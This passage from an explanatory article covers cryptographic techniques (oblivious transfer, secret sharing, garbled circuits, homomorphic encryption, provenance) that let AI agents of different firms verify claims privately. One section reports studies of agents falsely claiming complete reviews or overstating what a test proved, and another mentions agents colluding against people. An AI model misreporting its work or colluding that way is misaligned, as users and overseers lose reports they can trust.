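# Oblivious Computation and Formal Provenance: How Computational Agents Can Trust Each Other Without Full Disclosure

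## Believing a counterpart that keeps its data private

Oblivious computation and formal provenance are two groups of techniques that let agents with different owners rely on each other's claims without disclosing their private data to each other. An agent here is a program that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and exchanges messages with other programs; it may or may not contain a language model. In an oblivious computation, whoever performs or observes the work learns nothing about the private data beyond an agreed output. Provenance is a record of the sources a piece of data came from and the steps that produced it; it is formal when it has a fixed structure that a program can check. Cryptographers have worked on oblivious computation since the early 1980s, and researchers in databases and scientific computing took up provenance around 2000.

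CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, the home page of the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, a research centre with a base at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a new component supplier. One candidate's agent replies that its product meets the specification, that its carbon footprint is low and that the company is financially stable. The two firms have never dealt with each other. The buyer could check these claims against the supplier's production, emissions and financial records, but the supplier keeps them confidential because they would show a rival how it makes the component and what it pays for materials. The buyer also has secrets, such as the highest price it would accept, and the supplier wants some assurance that the buyer is serious.

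Today, people check claims that rest on private data. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) mentions certification bodies and slow manual vetting, such as flying somebody out to inspect a factory. An auditor of this kind reads the real books but passes on only a verdict. CCTI considers human auditors too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. The centre has a stake in the alternative, but its view is plausible, because a week's inspection makes little sense for a small order that two programs could otherwise conclude in seconds.

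### What each side reveals, and why the other should believe it

Without the auditor, her two jobs become two separate questions. What does each side reveal? And why should the other side believe the answer?

Oblivious computation limits what each side reveals. Suppose the supplier emits 412 kg of carbon dioxide per tonne of product and the buyer's limit is 500. Each agent enters its number into a joint protocol, and both learn only that the supplier's figure is under the limit. Neither sees the other's number. Hiding the limit matters too, because a supplier that knew it would know exactly how little it had to do to pass.

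Now suppose the true figure is 730 and the supplier's agent enters 412 anyway. The protocol still runs correctly, leaks nothing and returns the same bit, but the result is based on a false number. Kleppmann raises this objection to his own project, asking how cryptography could prove anything about a factory when it can prove only how one number relates to another. His answer is to start from data that outsiders already vouch for, such as bank records, which makes the proof's reliability depend on those sources.

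In *Provenance-based Trust for Grid Computing*, a position paper from the early 2000s, Moreau, Chapman and colleagues define provenance as an annotation that explains how a particular result was produced. In the grid, institutions pool computers and services, so a result may pass through several organisations that no longer work together by the time anyone questions it. They argue that a trustworthy record must be unforgeable and must unambiguously identify the services that took part. Where appropriate, it should also hold evidence that those services cannot later disown. They object to systems in which one component writes the whole record, because a third party then cannot check whether the work went as that component reported. In their design, every participant submits its own account, so a reader can compare A's description of a call to B with B's description of the same call.

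For the supplier, this would mean meter readings from the electricity company, invoices from the firms it buys from and delivery notes from its customers. The buyer could recompute the 412 for itself, but it would also learn the supplier's customer list, its input prices and a good part of its recipe. Moreau and colleagues recognise this loss of privacy. They call a provenance system a generalised form of audit, a "big brother" watching over everyone's shoulder, and they leave privacy as a requirement for later work. In one of their examples, organ transplant centres need to establish afterwards whether an allocation was the best match available, but the relevant patient records generally cannot leave the hospitals that hold them, partly because they are confidential.

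The buyer can't rely on a private computation if the supplier could have invented the inputs, but a complete record of their origin would expose data worth more to the supplier than the order. The buyer therefore needs reason to believe that the hidden number came from real records without seeing them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, are the main way to combine private computation with provenance records.

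### An agent's own assurance

A much simpler option is to ask the supplier's agent. If it contains a language model, it will readily reply "I checked, it is within policy." This is weak evidence, because a model can easily write that sentence without checking anything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' reports differ from what they did. They asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context window, then compared the final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single distinctive line was enough to count a file as touched. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed outright that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.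 The agents were not pressed to lie, and the prompt asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. These rates are for file review and may not carry over to checks on emissions or finances. But these agents were reporting to their own users, while a supplier's agent reporting to a buyer is also trying to make a sale.

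An agent can also run a real check but overstate what it proves. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that tested a plugin's start-up against a mock client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. An agent can also miss wrong data that looks plausible, such as an emissions figure with one digit changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents used deliberately faulty tools. The agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an open error message, and in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

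### Why funders took up the question in 2026

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the text of a research funding call, describes most present deployments as teams of agents under a single principal, where the supplier problem hardly arises. The funders expect that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and transact with one another. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call in June, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The call offers up to $10 million for research on topics that include ways for agents to verify each other's properties, authorisation and outputs, using zero-knowledge techniques where the information is strategically sensitive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues,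 2025), one of the papers behind the call, lists private information among the main risk factors when agents interact, because it can lead agents with the same goal to miscoordinate and agents with competing goals into conflict.

ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the budget of its Scaling Trust programme as nearly £50 million, of which the Cambridge centre's initial grant is £2.4 million. The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), argues that the time is right because agents are growing more capable, AI increasingly acts on the physical world, and advanced cryptography and secure hardware are becoming practical. However, ARIA considers the cryptography still impractical for many applications, and the hardware usable now but with weaker security guarantees. It lists as an open research question how an agent could verify that a manufacturing process took place as claimed, which is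 close to what the buyer in the example wants to know. ARIA also warns that success could do harm, because a physical world that agents can verify more easily is also easier to monitor, and agents that know cryptography might use it to collude against people.

### Encryption, hashes, signatures and commitments

A few standard tools recur in almost every scheme for private or verifiable computation.

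Encryption uses a key to turn a message into a ciphertext that only the holder of the decryption key can read. It protects the supplier's files on a disk or in transit. With ordinary encryption, though, somebody has to decrypt the data before computing anything useful from it, and whoever decrypts it can read all of it. Ordinary encryption alone therefore does not let the two agents compare 412 with 500 while keeping both numbers private.

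A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A brute-force search would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint of its input. If each entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry changes every later hash, and a reader who has kept the latest hash can detect the change.

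To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. If the electricity company signs a meter reading, the supplier can pass the reading on but cannot change it without detection. The signature does not show that the reading is correct. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, defines signed and hash-chained receipts for the actions of AI agents with the same limit. The receipts make tampering evident but do not certify that the recorded inputs were true or complete. Another individual IETF draft also states that its evidence does not establish that the recorded action was correct.

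A commitment fixes a secret without revealing it, much like a sealed envelope on a table. To commit to its emissions figure $m$, the supplier picks a long random string $r$ and sends the buyer

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

the hash of the two strings joined together. To open the commitment later, it reveals $r$ and $m$, and the buyer recomputes the hash. The scheme is *hiding* if $c$ tells the buyer nothing useful about $m$, and *binding* if the supplier cannot open $c$ to a different figure. The random string is essential. Without it, the buyer could hash every whole number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched. Commitments are useful when the order of events matters: a supplier that commits to 412 before it learns the limit cannot adjust the figure afterwards. It can, of course, commit to a lie.

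### Unlimited computing power and hard problems

Some cryptographic guarantees, called *information-theoretic*, hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The simplest example is the one-time pad, which combines a message bit by bit with a random key of the same length that the parties use only once. To someone without the key, the ciphertext is equally compatible with every message of that length, so more computing power does not help. Other guarantees are *computational*, meaning that breaking them would require solving a problem nobody knows how to solve in a feasible time.

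A single scheme can mix the two. The Pedersen commitment works in a group of prime order $q$ with two public elements $g$ and $h$, chosen so that nobody knows the exponent $x$ for which $h = g^x$. The supplier commits to $m$ with a random $r$ by sending

$$C = g^m h^r.$$

For any other figure $m'$, there is exactly one value, $r' = r + (m - m')/x \bmod q$, that produces the same $C$. The buyer therefore learns nothing about $m$ from $C$, however long it computes. But a supplier that found $x$ could use the same formula to calculate $r'$ and open the commitment to any figure. Finding $x$ is the discrete logarithm problem, which is believed to be hard for ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer could solve it.

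A commitment in which one party sends the other a single value cannot be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. If $C$ is compatible with every figure, a supplier with unlimited computing power can open it as any of them. If $C$ is compatible with only one figure, a buyer with unlimited computing power can search until it finds that figure. There is a case for making the hiding unconditional for trade secrets, because binding has to hold only until the supplier opens the commitment, whereas a buyer can store $C$ for decades and attack it with the computers available then.

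### How the parties may misbehave

Cryptographers also state what kind of misbehaviour a protocol withstands. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. An example is a supplier's agent that runs the agreed software but keeps a copy of all the traffic. A *malicious* party may deviate from the protocol in any way, such as by sending malformed messages, giving inconsistent answers or quitting once it has its own result. Protection against malicious parties usually takes more computation and communication, but it is safer to assume that a counterpart may be malicious when the firms have never dealt with each other.

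Even this stronger protection does not stop the supplier from entering 412 when the true figure is 730. Each party chooses its own input, so entering a false one does not count as a deviation from the protocol. A buyer can easily mistake a guarantee of "malicious security" for assurance that the supplier's figures are accurate.

### Senses of "oblivious"

In the theory of robot swarms, an oblivious robot keeps no memory of earlier rounds and chooses each move from what it observes at that moment. That meaning is unrelated to privacy, and this section does not use it.

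In cryptography, "oblivious" describes what a party does not learn, often an input or a choice. In oblivious transfer, a receiver gets one of several messages and the sender does not learn which. The hidden information can also be the pattern of access to stored data. Suppose the supplier keeps its encrypted records on a rented server. The server's operator cannot read them, but can see that the same block is fetched whenever a particular customer makes an enquiry, and may work out from this which products that customer buys. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) prevents this by storing and reading data in a way that hides which items a program reads. Comparing 412 with 500 involves one number on each side and no database to search, so the agents need only keep their inputs hidden.

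## Computing a joint result from private inputs

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. Andrew Yao posed the classic example, a comparison of two hidden numbers, in 1982. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The same problem arises in many sales. For example, a buyer will pay at most 70, and a seller will accept no less than 55. Both want to know whether a deal is possible before they bargain, but neither wants to reveal its limit.

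### Oblivious transfer

Michael Rabin introduced oblivious transfer in 1981, in a form that is unusual today. The sender has one message, the receiver gets it with probability one half, and the sender cannot tell whether it arrived. The sender encrypts the message with RSA, a public-key scheme that is secure only while nobody else can factor a large number $N = pq$. The receiver picks a random $x$ and sends back $x^2 \bmod N$. This has four square roots modulo $N$, which the sender can compute because it knows $p$ and $q$. The sender returns one of them without knowing which one the receiver started from. Half the time it is $x$ or $-x$, and the receiver learns nothing new. Otherwise it is a different root $y$, and the receiver can compute the greatest common divisor of $x - y$ and $N$, which is a prime factor of $N$, and use it to decrypt the message.

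Shimon Even, Oded Goldreich and Abraham Lempel published the more useful one-out-of-two form in 1985. The sender has two messages, and the receiver gets the one it chooses. To illustrate their protocol with small numbers, suppose the sender's messages are $m_0 = 6$ and $m_1 = 9$, and the receiver wants $m_1$.

1. The sender publishes an RSA key, $N = 33$ and $e = 3$, and keeps the matching secret exponent $d = 7$. It also sends two random numbers, $x_0 = 4$ and $x_1 = 20$.
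2. The receiver picks a random $k = 5$ and computes $k^3 = 125 \equiv 26 \pmod{33}$. It adds $x_1$, because it wants $m_1$, and sends $v = 26 + 20 \equiv 13$.
3. The sender does not know which number the receiver added, so it tries both. It computes $k_0 = (13 - 4)^7 \equiv 15$ and $k_1 = (13 - 20)^7 \equiv 5$.
4. The sender transmits $m_0 + k_0 = 21$ and $m_1 + k_1 = 14$.
5. The receiver subtracts its $k = 5$ from 14 and gets 9.

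Cubing only shuffles the numbers modulo 33, so $v$ is equally likely to take any value no matter which message the receiver wants. The sender therefore learns nothing about the choice, however much computing power it has. The receiver cannot work out $k_0$ without $d$, and in real use $N$ has more than 600 digits, so the receiver cannot find $d$ by factoring $N$.

Two parties can use oblivious transfer to compute the logical AND of their secret bits. The sender, who holds bit $a$, offers 0 as message 0 and $a$ as message 1. The receiver, who holds bit $b$, asks for message $b$ and gets $ab$, the AND of the two bits. Joe Kilian proved in 1988 that oblivious transfer is enough to compute any function securely. The public-key arithmetic it uses is slow, but oblivious transfer extension turns a hundred or so public-key transfers into millions that need little more than hashing.

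### Secret sharing and multiplication triples

Suppose three agents hold 12, 30 and 25 and want to learn only the total. They work modulo 101, keeping the remainder after division by 101. Each agent splits its input into three random shares that add up to the input, keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two agents.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's input, 12 | 45 | 80 | 89 |
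| B's input, 30 | 7 | 61 | 63 |
| C's input, 25 | 92 | 37 | 98 |
| Column total mod 101 | 43 | 77 | 48 |

Each agent then announces the total of its column, and $43 + 77 + 48 = 168 \equiv 67$, which is the sum of the inputs. B has seen only one share of A's input, 80, which is compatible with every possible input because the other two shares could add up to any value. The modulus has to be larger than the largest possible total, or the sum would wrap around.

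Multiplication is harder, because the product of two shared numbers contains terms that mix one agent's shares with another's. Donald Beaver's solution, from 1991, uses a triple prepared beforehand: random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$, all in shared form, so that no agent knows any of them. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the agents publish $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$. These reveal nothing, because $a$ and $b$ are random. Then

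$$xy = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c.$$

Everyone knows $d$ and $e$, so each agent can compute its share of $db + ea + c$ on its own, and one of them adds $de$. With $x = 12$, $y = 30$ and the triple $(50, 9, 46)$, the agents publish $d = 63$ and $e = 21$. Modulo 101, the terms $de$, $db$, $ea$ and $c$ are 10, 62, 40 and 46. They add up to 57 modulo 101, which matches $12 \times 30 = 360$ modulo 101.

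Each triple can be used for only one multiplication. If the agents used the same $a$ to mask two different inputs, subtracting the published values would reveal the difference between those inputs. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on shared data, rules out any reuse of masks for this reason. Since triples do not depend on the inputs, the agents can obtain them in advance, either from a trusted dealer or by running many oblivious transfers among themselves. Each multiplication then takes one short exchange. Independent multiplications can share a round of messages, but a chain of a thousand multiplications, each needing the result of the one before, takes a thousand rounds.

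### Garbled circuits

Yao's later method, presented in 1986, avoids those rounds. The parties first write the function as a circuit of logic gates. One of them, the garbler, encrypts the circuit gate by gate, and the other, the evaluator, runs it without seeing the values inside.

For an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$, the garbler picks two random 128-bit strings, called labels, for each wire, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. The labels are $A_0, A_1$ for the first input, $B_0, B_1$ for the second and $C_0, C_1$ for the output. For each combination of input values, the garbler then encrypts the correct output label under the two matching input labels.

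| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ AND $b$ | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $\mathrm{Enc}_{A_0,B_0}(C_0)$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $\mathrm{Enc}_{A_0,B_1}(C_0)$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $\mathrm{Enc}_{A_1,B_0}(C_0)$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $\mathrm{Enc}_{A_1,B_1}(C_1)$ |

The garbler shuffles the last column and sends only that. Suppose the garbler's bit is $a = 1$ and the evaluator's bit is $b = 0$. The garbler sends $A_1$, which looks like a random string. The evaluator uses oblivious transfer to get $B_0$ from the pair $B_0$ and $B_1$, so the garbler does not learn $b$ and the evaluator does not get $B_1$. With $A_1$ and $B_0$, the evaluator can decrypt exactly one row, which contains $C_0$. It cannot tell whether $C_0$ stands for 0 or 1, but it can use $C_0$ as a key for the next gate. For the final output wire, the garbler tells the evaluator which label stands for 0 and which stands for 1.

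Later work eliminated the encrypted rows for XOR gates and cut those for AND gates from four to two, or 32 bytes per gate. The parties must garble the circuit again for every run, because reusing it could give the evaluator both labels of a wire and let it decrypt rows it should not see.

### Does 70 exceed 55?

In seven binary digits, the buyer's limit of 70 is 1000110 and the seller's floor of 55 is 0110111. A comparison circuit can read the two numbers from the lowest digit upwards and carry along one bit $t$, which starts at 0 and records whether the buyer's number is larger on the digits read so far. With $x$ and $y$ as the current digits of the buyer and the seller, the update is

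$$t' = x \oplus \big((x \oplus t) \wedge (y \oplus t)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR and $\wedge$ is AND. If the digits are equal, $t$ stays as it was, and if they differ, $t$ becomes $x$. For 70 and 55, $t$ remains 0 through the six lower digits and becomes 1 at the highest, where the buyer has 1 and the seller has 0. The answer is yes.

The circuit has seven AND gates. If the seller garbles it, the encrypted rows take 224 bytes and the labels for the seller's digits take another 112. The buyer gets the labels for its digits through seven oblivious transfers, evaluates the circuit, decodes the last label and tells the seller the result. From this exchange, the buyer can learn only that the seller's floor is below 70, and the seller can learn only that the buyer's limit is above 55.

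This basic version assumes semi-honest parties. A malicious seller could garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs a digit of the buyer's limit, and the buyer would not notice because the rows would look just as random. To defend against this, the seller can garble many copies of the circuit, and the buyer can open and check a random selection and evaluate only the rest. Alternatively, the seller can give a zero-knowledge proof that it garbled the agreed circuit.

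### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets somebody without the key compute on ciphertexts. Some schemes support only one operation. In Paillier encryption, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their messages, but two encrypted messages can't be multiplied together. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses Paillier for the buyer-and-seller question. Before bargaining, the two agents test whether the buyer's maximum reaches the seller's minimum and learn one bit. The test takes 120 milliseconds on a high-end device. Roy and Singh report that it raises their negotiation success rate by 8% by screening out negotiations that could not succeed, though it makes no new deals possible.

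A fully homomorphic scheme allows both addition and multiplication, which are enough for any computation. The difficulty is noise, and a small scheme from 2010 shows why. The secret key is an odd number, here 1101. To encrypt a bit, the key holder adds the bit and a small even number to a random multiple of 1101. One encryption of 1 is $25 \times 1101 + 6 + 1 = 27{,}532$, and another is $14 \times 1101 + 10 + 1 = 15{,}425$. To decrypt, the key holder divides by 1101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The two remainders are 7 and 11, both odd, so both bits are 1.

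A server without the key can multiply the two ciphertexts. The remainder of the product is $7 \times 11 = 77$, which is odd, so the result correctly decrypts to $1 \times 1 = 1$. But the remainder, which carries the noise, has grown. If the server multiplies this result by itself, the remainder should be $77^2 = 5929$, but that is larger than 1101. It wraps around to 424, which is even, so the key holder decrypts 0 instead of 1.

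In 2009, Craig Gentry found a way to limit this noise, called bootstrapping. Decryption removes noise, but the server doesn't have the key. Gentry proposed giving the server an encrypted copy of the key and having it run the decryption procedure as a homomorphic computation. This produces a new encryption of the same value, whose noise depends only on the decryption procedure and not on earlier operations, so the server can continue computing. Bootstrapping works as long as the scheme can run its own decryption procedure and at least one more operation before the noise grows too large.

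Most work on running neural networks on encrypted data uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. A ciphertext has a limited number of levels. Each multiplication uses one, and bootstrapping restores them. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into a ciphertext and allows 13 levels for useful work, while its bootstrapping circuit has a depth of 15 multiplications. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bootstrapping took 18.8 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Using eight H100s only reduced this to 11.5 milliseconds, partly because the chips have to exchange data during the operation.

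### Rounds, traffic and computing time

| Method | Rounds | Communication | Computation | Who must be online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer | Two or three messages | Two masked messages per choice | Some public-key arithmetic, then mostly hashing | Sender and receiver |
| Secret sharing with triples | One per layer of multiplications | A few numbers per multiplication, plus the triples | Ordinary arithmetic | All computing parties, throughout |
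| Garbled circuits | A fixed number, however deep the circuit | About 32 bytes per AND gate | Fast symmetric encryption | Both parties while they pass labels, then the evaluator alone |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | One message each way | Large ciphertexts, but only for inputs and outputs | Very heavy | The server; the key holder only to encrypt and decrypt |

The best method often depends on the network. A secret-sharing protocol with a thousand rounds finishes quickly inside one data centre, but over a link with a 50-millisecond round trip it spends 50 seconds waiting. The network has little effect on homomorphic encryption, which is slow everywhere. Many systems combine methods, for example using homomorphic encryption for large matrix products and secret sharing or oblivious transfer for comparisons.

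Adding parties also slows the computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports runs of small neural networks on ordinary processors using CrypTen, a secret-sharing library. The runs took under a second with two parties and several seconds with five, excluding network delay.

### A private negotiation among 17 agents

Sakuma, Kawachi and Okuhara (2025), in the proceedings *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*, tested a joint computation much larger than comparing two prices. Up to 17 agents negotiate over which issues to include in a package. Each issue uses part of a shared budget, and each agent privately assigns a value to every issue. The protocol searches for a package with a high total value. It starts from a random package and repeatedly adds or removes one random issue. It keeps the change if the total improves, and sometimes keeps a worse package to avoid getting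 stuck.

An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein hid each agent's values but showed everyone the package at every step, so an observer could infer what the agents wanted from which changes survived. Sakuma and colleagues ran the entire search on secret shares and revealed only the final package and its total value. With 17 agents and at most 100 search steps, this took about 10,659 seconds (nearly three hours) and moved 2.3 terabytes of data. Running the search at the earlier protocol's level of privacy took 677 seconds and moved 71 gigabytes. These tests ran all parties on one laptop, without a real network. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a link of one gigabit per second would alone take about five hours.

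In the 16-agent runs, generating the random numbers used to make choices took 70.2% of the measured time, because the agents had to produce numbers that none of them knew. Generating candidate packages took 11.0% and updating the stored package took 7.7%. Adding up the agents' values, which is the purpose of the computation, took about 5%.

In Sakuma and colleagues' own breakdown, the measured steps took about 15 times as long with 16 agents as with 8. They suggest that run time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, which would make it only four times as long. Random-number generation alone went from 142 seconds to 5,276. Some of the increase may come from running everything on one laptop with 11 processor cores. A fully private negotiation of this size is possible on ordinary hardware, but a three-hour wait is too long for agents that expect to trade in seconds.

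### Running a language model on hidden inputs

An agent that runs its language model on its owner's hardware can use the model to produce a figure from unencrypted text and enter only that figure into the joint protocol. Private inference, which means running a model on an input that the model's host cannot read, is needed when the text and the model have different owners. For example, the supplier might want to use a rented model on its confidential records.

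A model ordinarily spends most of its running time multiplying large matrices, but under MPC or homomorphic encryption, most of the time goes to the small steps between those multiplications, such as the softmax function that turns scores into weights. These steps need exponentials, divisions or comparisons, which the parties have to build from many additions and multiplications or approximate with polynomials.

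*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026. It compiles the cost per token (a word or piece of a word) for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and extrapolates to 70 billion.

| System | Who computes | Time per token, 7–13 billion | Data per token, 7–13 billion | Projected time, 70 billion |
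|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers, with keys from a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | About 2 min |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB | About 27 min |
| BumbleBee | Client and server, mixed methods | 832 s | 5.6 GB | About 2.3 h |
| NEXUS | Server alone, homomorphic | About 28 min, or 52 s each in a batch of 32 | – | About 4 h, or 7.6 min each in a batch |

Without encryption, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so Das and colleagues estimate the slowdown at three to five orders of magnitude. SIGMA's times are the shortest partly because they exclude preparation. At 70 billion parameters, the keys for one query would total about 1.4 terabytes and take about 20 minutes to transfer over a fast local network, ten times as long as the computation that uses them.

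A later system by Ma and colleagues runs 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA on smaller models of the BERT and GPT-2 type, and it needs 20–24% less key material. These are improvements, but running time and key size remain at the same order of magnitude.

Homomorphic encryption has advanced faster. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen et al. (2026) ran Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a 128-token encrypted input in 366.4 seconds on one H100. An older way of arranging the data in ciphertexts took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. You et al. processed 128 private tokens with the same model in 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 chips. Sylph, a specialised system, had a reported time of 20 seconds on eight chips in January. These times cover only reading the prompt. Writing an answer takes another pass through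 the model for each new token.

Much of the gain comes from better software running the same mathematics. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, You and colleagues cut the time for BERT-Base, a small language model, from a reported 602 seconds to 24.6 while keeping the original encrypted algorithm. Further gains of this kind may well be possible. Even so, the largest model that any of the 62 systems ran under full conventional protection, in 2024, has 13 billion parameters, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. The systems are also hard to compare. Of 1,891 possible pairs, Das and colleagues found only one that matched in model, threat assumptions and accounting, and in that pair one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system.

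For agents that distrust each other, security assumptions may matter more than speed. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four withstand malicious ones. Fan and colleagues' design assumes that the server follows the protocol. It keeps the client's prompt private, but it doesn't stop a dishonest server from running a cheaper model and returning that model's answer.

A narrower problem takes far less computation to solve. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) hides only the input and requires the model's weights to be public. The client adds a random mask $x'$ to its data $x$ and sends the sum to the server, which multiplies it by a weight matrix $M$ in the ordinary way. The client then subtracts $Mx'$ from the result to get $Mx$. Computing $Mx'$ directly would take as much work as computing $Mx$, so the client builds each mask from a few columns of a public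 table whose products with $M$ anyone can compute in advance. The client computes the softmax and similar steps itself and checks the server's multiplications, so a malicious server cannot pass off wrong results.

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the trusted side takes 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, excluding the time to prepare the masks. This is close to ordinary speed, but the trusted side in that test was a data-centre chip with a very fast link to the server. Each matrix multiplication requires a round of messages, and each token requires a few hundred multiplications. Over the internet, with a 10-millisecond round trip, the client would wait seconds for each token. The method also doesn't work for a company that wants to keep its model secret, because the client has to know the weights.

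## What multi-party protocols guarantee and what their results still reveal

When the buyer and the seller compared 70 with 55, each learned one bit if both followed the protocol. To define what a protocol guarantees when someone cheats, cryptographers compare it with an imaginary helper that everyone trusts, called the *ideal functionality*. The helper receives each party's input privately, computes the agreed function and gives each party its result.

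### Comparison with a trusted helper

*Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) lists five properties that a protocol should have: privacy, correct results, inputs that the cheaters choose independently of everyone else's, results that nobody can block, and fairness, which means that cheaters get their results only if the honest parties get theirs. Privacy doesn't guarantee independent inputs. With some encryption schemes, a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid of \$100 into a valid encrypted bid of \$101 without learning the original, so an auction can keep every bid private and still be rigged. Lindell objects to defining security by a list because the list may leave out a property that a particular application needs.

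The standard definition avoids this problem. Take any attacker that controls some of the parties in the real protocol. The protocol is secure if there is a second program, the *simulator*, that achieves the same effect in the imaginary world, where it sees only the inputs and outputs of the parties under the attacker's control. In symbols, for all inputs $x$,

$$\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A}(x) \approx \mathrm{IDEAL}_{F,S}(x).$$

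The left side is everything the attacker $A$ obtains from protocol $\pi$, together with the honest parties' results. The right side is the same for the simulator $S$ and the helper $F$. The sign $\approx$ can mean that the two distributions are identical, or only that no feasible computation can tell them apart.

Suppose that B, one of the three agents that added 12, 30 and 25 modulo 101, is semi-honest. It received the shares 80 and 37, heard A and C announce column totals of 43 and 48, and learned the sum, 67. The simulator is given only B's input, 30, and the sum. It splits 30 into shares as B did, keeping 61, and picks two random incoming shares, say 15 and 60, so B's column now adds up to 35. It then picks a random announcement for A, say 20, and calculates C's as $67 - 35 - 20 = 12$. The simulated messages have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. B could therefore have generated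 such a transcript by itself from its input and the sum, so it learned nothing beyond the sum from the real messages.

For a malicious party, the simulator must also work out which input that party is effectively using and pass it to the helper. All five properties then follow because they hold in the imaginary world. Engineers can also use the definition without knowing how a protocol works, by imagining the helper in its place and asking whether their application would be safe. If it wouldn't be, better cryptography won't fix it.

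### How many parties may cheat

In the 1980s, cryptographers proved that parties can compute any function securely, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how many of the $n$ parties the attacker controls. Lindell summarises the main results:

| Parties the attacker controls | Conditions | Guarantee against malicious parties |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than $n/3$ | Messages arrive within a known time, and each pair has an authenticated channel | Everyone gets a correct result; unconditional if the channels are also private |
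| Fewer than $n/2$ | As above, plus a broadcast channel | Everyone gets a correct result; can be unconditional |
| $n/2$ or more | A hardness assumption | Private inputs and no wrong results, but cheaters can stop the honest parties from getting one |

A broadcast channel delivers the same message to everyone, so a cheater can't tell B one thing and C another.

The fractions come from a form of secret sharing that Adi Shamir invented in 1979. A dealer makes the secret the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree $t$ and gives each party one point on the curve. It takes $t+1$ points to determine the curve, and any $t$ reveal nothing about the secret. When the parties multiply two shared secrets, the degree doubles, so they need $2t+1$ points to recover the product, which requires $t < n/2$. Malicious parties may also report false points. Correcting up to $t$ false points on a curve of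 degree $t$ takes at least $3t+1$ points, which requires $t < n/3$. Beaver showed in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* how to get back to $n/2$ without unproven assumptions, by having parties prove statements about their shared values, which exposes the false ones.

With 17 agents, the limits are five and eight cheaters. These limits apply to independent parties, not programs. If one firm secretly runs nine of the 17 agents, there is no honest majority. Agents with different owners may also share a software flaw that lets an intruder take over many of them at once.

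With two agents, a single cheater is half of the parties, so a buyer and a supplier on their own always fall in the bottom row of the table. They can move to a higher row by splitting their inputs among three outside servers, as some of the private-inference systems do, but then they must trust that no two of those servers collude.

A *covert* attacker falls between semi-honest and malicious: it cheats only if it is likely to get away with it. Suppose a seller garbles ten copies of a circuit, and the buyer opens nine at random and evaluates the tenth. A seller that includes one bad copy escapes detection with probability 1/10. The 90% chance of being caught may deter a firm that would lose a contract or pay a penalty, but it would hardly deter an agent that can return under a new name.

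### Quitting with the result in hand

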